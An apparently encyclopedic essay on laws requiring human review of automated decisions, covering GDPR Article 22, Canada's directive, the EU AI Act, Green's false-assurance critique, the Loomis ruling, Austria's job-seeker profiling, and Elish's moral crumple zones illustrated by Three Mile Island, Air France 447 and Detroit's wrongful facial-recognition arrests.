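# Human Oversight Mandates: False Assurance, Moral Crumple Zones and the Replies

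## What human oversight requirements ask for

Human oversight requirements allow an organisation to use an automated system for a consequential decision only if a person checks its output or at least has the power to step in. Such decisions include who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and who waits for trial in jail. The requirements appear in data protection statutes, directives for government agencies and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

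Suppose a benefits office runs every claim through software that scores the risk of fraud. One claimant has declared a part-time wage, but the tax records under his name show two jobs. The software returns a high score and recommends stopping his payments. An officer must open the file and confirm or reject the recommendation before anything happens. Lawmakers who require this review hope that she will notice if the second job belongs to another man with the same name. They also hope she will use judgement the software lacks, for instance if the claimant has a hardship that no form records. And they want the decision to come from somebody who looked at his case.

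Human oversight in this sense is a person's power and duty to check, change or stop what an automated system decides or does in a particular case. The officer is the reviewer, and if she departs from the recommendation she overrides it. Because the payments cannot stop until she acts, she is a human in the loop. If the software stopped payments by itself while she watched a screen and could intervene, she would be on the loop. People use the two phrases loosely, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. The decision waits if she is in the loop and goes through if she is on it.

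Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, starts from an old difficulty in public administration. Judges, police officers and welfare workers must apply the same rules to everyone while also responding to individual circumstances. Governments adopt algorithms for accuracy and consistency, then worry about errors, bias and rigidity. Requiring human review is appealing because it seems to keep the benefits of algorithms while fixing these problems.

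Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the key word or phrase in each. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen call for officials to keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He did not draw a random sample, and ten of the documents concern either American criminal-justice risk scores or one child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. All ten are in the discretion group, so the totals are a poor guide to how common each approach is. The split by type of document is more informative. Of the 23 laws and bills, 20 use the "solely" wording, which Green ranks as the least demanding, and only two call for meaningful input. The other five calls for meaningful input come from regulators and advisory bodies.

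### Limits on "solely" automated decisions

The model for this group is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that the article is worded as a right but works as a general ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it. Where an exception applies, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

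Article 22 can therefore bring in a reviewer at two points. In the ordinary case, she acts before the decision, and her involvement takes the decision outside the ban. Under an exception, the software decides first and she reviews the case only if the claimant asks, by which time his payments may have stopped.

Many countries have copied the formula. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, much as Europe does, while Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow them with protections. Twelve of the laws and bills that Green counted include a right to request human involvement after a decision.

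Article 22 bans only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, this lets an office escape the ban by having someone click "confirm" on each recommendation. This is nominal review, or rubber-stamping, which exists on paper but cannot or does not affect the outcome. European data protection regulators addressed the gap early in joint guidelines, which require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider information besides the system's output. The UK Information Commissioner's Office likewise says that a decision does not leave Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The question of how much a reviewer must do has since reached the courts.

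Organisations must also tell people about solely automated decisions and give them some account of the logic. Levitina points out that an organisation with a reviewer in place may conclude that its decisions fall outside Article 22 and so tell the benefits claimant nothing about the software, which leaves him no reason to ask whether the review was real.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states' first compromise draft, a negotiating text that did not settle the matter, had dropped the change.

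### Keeping officials' discretion

Documents in the discretion group assume that an official decides, and stress that the algorithm must not bind her. Allegheny County, for example, answered fears about its child-welfare score by saying that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect and relied on judges to use their discretion in weighing the score for each defendant.

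Canada's federal government has more detailed requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive sorts systems into four levels by the impact of the decisions they are used for, from Level I (little or no impact, brief and reversible) to Level IV (very high impact, often irreversible). Under the April 2023 version, decisions at Levels I and II "may be rendered without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision.

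Documentation and training requirements also rise with the level. Level II requires documentation on how the system works, Level III adds training courses, and Level IV makes the courses recurring and requires a way to verify that staff took them. A Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head before it can run, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government spending and administration. So the Canadian rules already combine review of individual cases with some control over whether a department may use the system.

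Two features of the directive matter for comparison with Europe. First, it applies even where an officer has the last word. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, so a department cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, as an organisation might try to do under Article 22. Second, the department itself carries out the impact assessment that sets the level, so whether the law requires the benefits officer at all depends on how her own employer answers the questionnaire.

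### "Meaningful" input and the AI Act

Requirements for meaningful review are meant to rule out officers who simply approve whatever the system recommends. Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven documents, but he identified three things they seem to require of a reviewer. She must be able to disagree with the system, with the competence and authority to override it. She must understand how it reaches its outputs. She must also weigh its recommendation with everything else relevant to the case instead of relying on it.

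Green placed the AI Act in this group when it was still a proposal. The Act has been law since August 2024, and it spells out those three demands in more detail than the earlier texts. It divides the work between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the benefits example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

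The provider's side is in *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it with amendments up to 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems (a legal category that takes in many uses in employment, education, credit and policing) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies in its operation;
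- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The fourth ability suits a human in the loop and the fifth a human on the loop. Under the Act, the choice of arrangement depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Deployers of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

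The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system of the kinds listed in the Act's Annex III, even if the system only assists in the decision. This closes, for those systems, the gap in notice that Levitina found in the GDPR.

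The over-reliance in the second item on the list is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less than one otherwise would. Psychologists distinguish two errors that follow from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. For example, the officer passes a claim with an obvious typing mistake in the income box because the score was low. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the officer stops the man's payments even though a letter in the file shows that the second job is not his. A reviewer who is there to catch the software's mistakes can make either error.

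Article 14's requirement on automation bias is modest. Providers must enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but a reviewer who is aware of it may still defer to the system. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers and argues that this does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The benefits office, for example, decides how many files the officer must clear in a day and what happens to her if she wrongly overrides the score. Article 26 obliges the office to give her support, but it also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

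That last omission leaves room for two readings of "meaningful". In the GDPR guidelines, it describes the reviewer's position, meaning her authority, competence and access to other information. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, uses a stricter sense in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where meaningful oversight is active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. An office could satisfy the guidelines with a job description, a training record and a full case file, but to satisfy the supervisor's definition it would need to know whether the reviewer's interventions make the decisions better. The supervisor's paper offers no legal interpretation, so its definition is a standard of good practice that no one can enforce as it stands.

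### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to anyone yet. The duties for Annex III systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delays to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance.

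Some older systems may never come under these duties. If a system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep using a high-risk credit tool introduced in early 2027 without these duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Any evidence on how review works in Europe before the end of 2027 is about the GDPR, national law and voluntary practice, so it cannot show whether the AI Act's fuller list of conditions makes a difference.

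### Where the positions part

Nobody in this dispute defends an officer who signs without looking. Green objects that the requirements give false assurance, because most reviewers cannot do what the rules expect and their presence makes flawed systems seem acceptable. He wants institutional oversight to replace review of single cases as the main safeguard. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that any planned review works and win public approval. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social side of automation, focuses on the reviewer. Her term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Other critics want to redesign the whole process around the person or, in some settings, remove the reviewer.

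Defenders of individual review answer that catching errors is only one of its purposes, because claimants also have an interest in being heard by someone who can change the result. Levitina takes a middle position, accepting that review may fail to protect people and can make matters worse. She proposes setting standards for reviewers and continuing to test whether their control has any effect.

Much of this depends on whether reviewers, in experiments and in real offices, catch enough of a system's mistakes to outweigh the good recommendations they wrongly reject. If they do, Green's case loses its main support. Otherwise, defenders of human review must justify it by its other purposes or show that better conditions would change the result. Either way, someone has to be able to tell real review from nominal review. The sides dispute whether courts and regulators can do this, and what an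 office would have to measure to prove its review is real. They also disagree about who in practice gets blamed after a failure, and about whether agencies adopt poor systems because a reviewer makes them look safe or would have bought them anyway. Nearly all the older evidence concerns people checking one recommendation at a time. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, may ask the same person for approval hundreds of times, and how much of the argument applies to that situation is an open question.

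## The argument that review requirements give false assurance

Critics of review requirements do not need to assume careless officers or cynical agencies. Green, whose version of the argument is the fullest, begins with lawmakers and judges who have good reason to worry about an algorithm, and asks what a reviewer does about the worry. Step by step, his argument is this:

1. Some algorithms used in serious decisions make errors, treat groups unfairly or ignore individual circumstances, so lawmakers and judges would not let them decide alone.
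2. They accept these algorithms because a person will review the output and put such failings right.
3. People cannot reliably do this.
4. So the failings are still there when the algorithm goes into use.
5. An authority that would refuse an algorithm without a reviewer therefore has no good reason to accept it with one.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about why particular authorities approved particular systems, which anyone can check against the record. Step 3 is an empirical claim about human performance, and the argument depends mostly on it. Green writes that "the vast majority" of the research supports it, though he also cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's child-welfare score in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He intends steps 4 and 5 to follow by reasoning alone. He also claims that the requirements lead agencies to adopt poor systems they would otherwise have fixed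 or dropped, but the five steps do not depend on this further empirical claim.

Step 3 can be true even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 100 honest claimants in a month and the officer clears 20 of them. Her work matters a great deal to those 20, but whoever approved the software expecting her to catch its mistakes was wrong about the other 80.

Apart from the experiments on reviewers, Green has another reason to expect review to fail. Agencies buy algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff do, and then they ask the same staff to check the predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", and Green thinks that judging a prediction is harder than making one. The argument is weaker than it looks, because an officer who predicts fraud worse than the software over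 thousands of files may still beat it on one file if she has a letter that the software never received. The irony is a reason to doubt her only where she and the software have the same information.

The agency could also answer step 5 by saying that the right comparison is with an officer who has no software, and who may make more mistakes than the officer and software together. Green accepts there is evidence that algorithms predict better than public servants. But the agency would then be justifying the algorithm by its quality, and would have to demonstrate that quality instead of pointing to the reviewer.

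### *State v. Loomis*

Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which let sentencing judges consult COMPAS. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge then received a background report with COMPAS scores attached, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

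The prosecutor relied on the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis's two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, kept the method secret, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took his gender into account. A defence expert testified that sentencing judges did not know how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that if the report had never mentioned COMPAS, "the sentence would have been exactly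 the same".

The state's high court upheld the sentence without finding that the scores were accurate. It noted that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and it cited studies with conflicting findings. One, an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones (Northpointe disputed this). The justices said they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of the research.

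Instead they set conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also warn that:

- the method is secret;
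- the scores pick out high-risk groups, not individuals;
- some studies question how the tool classifies minority offenders;
- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered the complaint about group data by pointing out that the state's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. The court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

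This case documents steps 1 and 2. The justices said that a score which determined the sentence would raise due process problems, and they relied on the judge's discretion to prevent that. It is less clear that discretion can prevent it. Suppose a judge reads the warning that some studies question how COMPAS treats minority offenders. He could discount every minority defendant's score or none of them, but he cannot tell from the warning which scores are wrong. The high court declined to assess the research and left trial judges to decide how much weight a score deserves in light of it.

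Green also accuses the court of circular reasoning. If a judge must always give the same sentence he would have given without the score, there is no reason to show it to him. If the score sometimes changes his sentence, somebody has to show that the changes are for the better, and his freedom to ignore the score does not show that.

This argument is conceptual, and it fits the court's reasons for upholding Loomis's sentence better than it fits the court's rule. The justices listed uses in which a score plainly could alter a decision, such as steering a low-risk offender away from prison or choosing the conditions of probation, although Green reads the judgment as allowing scores only if they do not alter decisions. The court's limit, that a score may not be determinative, is looser than a requirement that it have no effect. In Loomis's own case, however, the justices relied on the absence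 of any effect, finding that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". A court can therefore answer the charge of circularity by admitting that scores influence sentences, but it then needs evidence that the influence is good, and in 2016 Wisconsin had no validation study of its own.

The finding of "little or no weight" also relies heavily on the judge's own account. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. This suggests that the sentence was within the normal range, but it does not show that the score had no effect. Green cites experiments with simulated cases in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk, and he argues that people do not notice this effect. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote separately in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a judge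 who considers such a tool must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This helps an appeal court follow the judge's reasons, but if Green is right, an honest judge could unknowingly leave out the score's influence.

The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, presented the ruling as good news. Its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it does quote the condition that judges must use the tool properly. The judgment took no position on whether the scores were reliable, but it still gave the vendor something to advertise. This is roughly what Green means when he writes that review requirements legitimise flawed systems.

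### The dilemma about overrides

Regulators trying to rule out rubber-stamping often look at how frequently reviewers disagree with the system. Green reports that the European data protection guidelines and the UK regulator both warn that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. Developers and agencies also point to overrides as a safeguard, and Northpointe's guide encourages staff to override the computed risk where appropriate.

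Green disagrees, arguing that an agency that wants frequent overrides is in effect admitting that its algorithm is unfit for the job. If the agency doubts the algorithm's accuracy, or the algorithm leaves out something the decision requires, Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

The number of overrides gives little assurance that review is reducing mistakes. Suppose software recommends either stopping or continuing payment in 100 benefits files and is wrong on ten. An officer who overrides ten files at random will, on average, correct one mistake and create nine new ones, so the total rises from ten to 18. If wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly continuing one matter equally, more than half of her overrides must be right for her review to do any good. That is more than five times the one in ten she would get right by chance.

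Yet a good officer might manage it. The dilemma is strongest against a system that makes errors on all kinds of files, and weaker against one that is right on ordinary files and wrong on unusual ones. The agency cannot add a variable for a hardship that no form records, and having someone read the letter in the file may be the easiest way to find it. Green doesn't say how many overrides are too many. His answer to the case of unusual files repeats step 3: reviewers will fail to weigh the score properly against the letter, because of automation bias and because people give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. So the dilemma works against a mostly sound system only if reviewers really are bad at choosing what to override, which is an empirical question.

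### Precise algorithm, "second opinion"

Agencies can also change how they describe an algorithm depending on who is asking. Green's example comes from Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, who studied documents that the Austrian public employment service (AMS), its contractor and various oversight bodies produced before and during the tests of a new profiling system. The AMS announced the system in October 2018. It sorts job seekers into three groups:

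| Group | Predicted prospects | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | more than a 66% chance of at least three months' work within seven months | less |
| B | everyone else | most of the money |
| C | less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work within two years | less, through an outside institution |

The AMS reasoned that expensive programmes did little for people in groups A and C. One published example of the model lowered a person's score for being a woman.

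The AMS defended the system by saying that it aimed for "the highest objectivity possible". Supporters of the system pointed out that caseworkers had judged job seekers' chances more pessimistically than the software did. The contractor reported that between 81% and 91% of the people placed in group C belonged there, depending on the model and the population. The other 9% to 19% stood to get less help than the agency's own criteria would have given them.

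The contractor's first paper did not describe how caseworkers would use the scores. In May 2019, after public criticism, a second paper described the algorithm's suggestion as a "second opinion". The president of the AMS said that caseworkers would correct the "weaknesses of the system", and the agency expected them to consider motivation and other qualities that the model could not capture. Green objects that this lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's precision and point to the human when someone finds a fault.

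The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other. A prediction can be good on average and still need correcting for things it leaves out, and the AMS admitted that its predictions left out soft skills. But the agency treated the caseworkers' pessimism as a reason to prefer the software, then relied on their judgement to correct it. It also wanted faster consultations, while expecting caseworkers to explain each classification to the job seeker and give reasons for overruling it. Allhutter and colleagues note that consultations in Austria were already short and that caseworkers had no way of knowing when a prediction was wrong.

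According to the same study, calling the system a support tool for caseworkers also kept it outside the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, and was the only reason Austrian equal treatment law allowed the model to include characteristics such as gender. This is good evidence for step 2, because the promise of review had legal effects as well as reassuring the public. The study does not show how caseworkers behaved, since the AMS had not yet introduced the system nationwide when the researchers wrote.

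### Reviewers who only seem to decide

A simpler form of the argument, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that some people who appear to review decisions have no power over them. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, call this "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature kept from an earlier version of a thing after it has lost its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. They distinguish whether a person has meaningful influence over individual cases from whether the person appears to have it, two questions that people usually confuse.

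| | A person really has influence | Nobody really has influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | manifest humanity | skeuomorphic humanity |
| **Nobody appears to** | faux automation | full automation |

Their everyday example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because his proof of insurance is on his phone rather than on paper. The driver sees a human being and assumes that a good argument might change her mind, but she has no authority to make an exception. This harms him because he cannot really contest the decision. It also harms the public, because voters cannot debate whether to automate a decision if they believe that people are still making it.

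Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept some cases. A care robot with a human manner might comfort a patient, and they think a human messenger for a grave diagnosis can be worth keeping even if a machine made the prediction. Nobody in those cases relies on the human appearance as a check on errors. The benefits officer is different, because her presence is the law's reason for allowing the software. The table also treats influence as all or nothing, which its inventors admit is a simplification. Wisconsin's judges have full authority over sentences, so they fall in the "manifest humanity" box, but Green's objection to *Loomis* still applies to them. His argument therefore covers reviewers who have real power and use it badly, and it needs evidence about their performance. For reviewers without power, the only empirical question is how many there are.

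The incentives the law creates may be part of the answer. Green credits Veale and Edwards (2018) and Wagner (2019) with the point that rubber-stamping is a way around Article 22 of the GDPR. Wagner calls the result "quasi-automation". According to Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, he argues that human rights protections in laws like the GDPR assume the person in the process has some agency, and that a person with none is only "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions".

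The newest name for the problem is "humanwashing", from *Humanwashing* by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026). It is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a product sound kinder to the environment than it is. They object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. In engineering, it described a remote operator who received readings from a machine's sensors and sent back instructions that changed what the machine did next. People also use "in the loop" to mean kept informed. Wilson and colleagues argue that decisions about people have no return path like the operator's, and that the phrase suggests control in arrangements that may offer only information.

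They are probably right that the phrase hides more than it explains, but the safeguard can still be good even if the metaphor is bad. An officer who can stop a wrong decision has control over it, whether or not anything loops back to the software. They advise asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. They conclude that if the human has no evident effect, the claim is likely to be humanwashing. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which seems fair, but "no evident effect" covers both an office that has tested its reviewers and found them useless and one that has never tested them. The paper presents no new data on reviewers, and relies on Green and on a review of experiments for the claim that adding a human often fails to help.

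Green has another objection, which would hold even if reviewers caught every error. He points out that critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance and would object at least as much if it were accurate. Better review would then make an unjust system harder to oppose. This objection has force for anyone who already thinks the system unjust, but it is not about false assurance, because the assurance about errors would be true. Someone who accepts police use of facial recognition in principle would count perfect review in its favour. Green adds that even reliable review would weaken the accountability of the officials and vendors who chose the system, since people would look first at the reviewer after a failure.

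## The argument that reviewers become moral crumple zones

Green's point that people look first at the reviewer after a failure has a longer history in the study of industrial accidents. The anthropologist Elish (2019) named the pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in her cases the person takes the blame and the technology's reputation is undamaged.

She writes about operators of complex machines, not reviewers of benefit claims. Review requirements are relevant to her argument because they deliberately put someone in the same position. If a benefits office must have an officer confirm every recommendation, then whenever a recommendation is mistaken, the officer who confirmed it can be blamed.

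### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor. Automatic systems shut the reactor down and started backup pumps within seconds. A relief valve then opened to let out pressure, as designed, but it jammed open and cooling water drained away. Other valves, left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply.

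According to Elish, nothing in the control room showed the operators that those valves were closed. They also could not directly read the level of cooling water in the steam generator, and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they decided there was too much water and switched off the pumps that the automatic system had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

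Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's report opened with operators turning a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found "systemic" problems and recommended more attention to how people and machines interact. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident to a minor incident if not for human failures.

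That is probably true, but it singles out one of several causes. The accident might also have been minor with a working relief valve or a better gauge. Elish adds that managers had known about trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that they had workers cut corners on valve tests to save money. These were human failures too, but "human error" usually referred to the people in the control room.

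### Air France 447

In the Airbus A330, a "fly-by-wire" aircraft, the pilot's stick sends instructions to a computer, which moves the controls. Normally the computer overrides any instruction that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. If a sensor fails, the plane can switch to a mode without this protection.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of a plane flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without them, and the two junior pilots in the cockpit suddenly had to fly by hand without the usual protection. They had spent most of their careers in Airbus planes, watching the automation more than flying. One of them pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down. The wings stall at an angle of about 10 degrees, and the plane reached 23 and later 41.

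The design made the mistake harder to notice. The two control sticks gave no physical feedback, so one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back and neither knew. At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

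The French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's responses and training among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots. CNN's story described their "total loss of cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

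Elish thinks rules, as well as headlines, steer blame towards pilots. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, no certificate covers the failure and only the pilot is left to blame. The certification guide Elish cites is American and covers smaller aircraft than an A330, so it illustrates how a rule can steer blame but does not show that this rule did so after the crash.

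### What makes a moral crumple zone

Elish's definition comes down to three conditions:

- people blame a particular person for the failure;
- that person had only limited control over what the system did;
- something about the system, such as its design, the rules around it or the way the press covers accidents, directs the blame to whoever was closest.

Elish does not think every automated system turns its operators into moral crumple zones, and gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the mid-1980s this radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while indicating that it had not, so the technician would deliver another. The technicians had physically given the overdoses, yet a *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake" and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.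 Elish points out that the technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The technicians, who could see nothing wrong, escaped blame, while the nuclear operators and the pilots took it. The operators knew that something was wrong but, in Elish's view, lacked the information and authority to fix it. The pilots had enough information, but she argues that the system left them badly placed to act on it. A reviewer with a full case file and the power to override is most like the pilots. Giving her more of the authority that the AI Act and the GDPR guidelines call for makes her more useful but also easier to blame.

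Three other situations resemble a moral crumple zone. To see how they differ, suppose the benefits office's software wrongly stops a man's payments and the newspapers find out.

In ordinary scapegoating, somebody picks a culprit. The head of an office might announce the dismissal of an officer who never handled the file. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, because the officer signed the form and the software passed its tests. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, which summarizes an early version of the paper, describes the person as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The 2019 article instead describes a component that bears them "accidentally or intentionally".

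In a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be blamed, for example when the software learned a pattern its makers could not have foreseen and everyone involved took reasonable care. In a moral crumple zone, the officer gets the blame that could fairly go to others, such as the manager who set a target of 200 files a day. Elish connects the two by saying that operators absorb responsibility where there is a gap in accountability.

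Negligence is the simplest case. The officer had the time, the authority and a letter in the file showing that the second job belonged to someone else, but she did not open the letter. Blaming her is fair because she had real control.

Two accidents and a handful of headlines are weak evidence that moral crumple zones are common. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and says she is writing about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in America, not about legal liability. She expected the pattern to recur with self-driving cars, and cites the test driver in a fatal Uber crash in 2018, but court records and experiments are needed to show how often blame falls this way.

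### The Detroit arrest

In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams outside his home near Detroit, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a theft of five watches that he had not committed. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented him, calls it the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial recognition match (*Williams v. City of Detroit*). The case is a useful test of Elish's idea because several people were supposed to check the match before anyone acted on it.

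Detroit had no trained examiner on duty, so the Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the shop's video through a database of nearly 50 million faces. According to CBS News (2021), an old driving licence photo of Williams came ninth among 243 possible matches. An analyst sent it to Detroit as a lead. O'Brien (2020), in *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, reported that the lead was headed by a warning in bold capitals that it was not probable cause for arrest.

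A Detroit detective showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. The prosecutor's office approved a warrant without knowing this. The police department's own slides, *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024), confirm that the detective left this out of his report.

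The police chief, James Craig, apologised. Kelly (2020), in *‘Shoddy investigative work’*, reported that he blamed the investigators and defended the software. The following year he told CBS News that the department had disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from his post, and that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". A manager at DataWorks Plus, which supplied the state police system, also criticised the investigation. Nelson (2020), in *Faulty Facial Recognition Algorithm Leads to Arrest of Innocent Man*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting, quotes him calling it "thin all the way around". He admitted that his company's checks on the algorithms it sold were not "scientific".

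So the first condition holds, though blame also reached a commander, and the county prosecutor apologised for her office. The third holds too, because the match came with a warning to be careful, which also made the detective responsible for whatever happened next.

The second condition, limited control, is harder to judge. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the department never trained the detective in facial recognition, line-ups or warrant requests. It also alleges that the report he received gave neither the system's confidence in the match nor the other candidates, so he could not have seen from it that Williams was ninth on the list. But the complaint also accuses him of never checking where Williams was on the day of the theft, and of misleading the magistrate. The software did not prevent him from phoning to check Williams's whereabouts or from telling the prosecutor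 who the witness was.

The detective controlled much of the investigation but had no say in the decision to use facial recognition without rules. Detroit's police began using the technology in 2016 but didn't issue a detailed directive until September 2019, six months after the search for the watch thief. The department concludes in its slides that its current policy would have prevented the incident. When Craig said that facial recognition had not failed, he left out the leaders who introduced it without a policy. The detective therefore seems to have been negligent and also to have served as a moral crumple zone, because blaming him protected the software and the people who had introduced it.

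It happened again in 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reported that Craig's successor, James White, blamed "very, very poor investigative work". Yet he also banned photos found by facial recognition from line-ups, reasoning that a search is bound to produce at least a lookalike. This weakens the clean division between human and machine error, because the software finds people who resemble the suspect, and putting one of them in a line-up makes a witness more likely to make a mistake.

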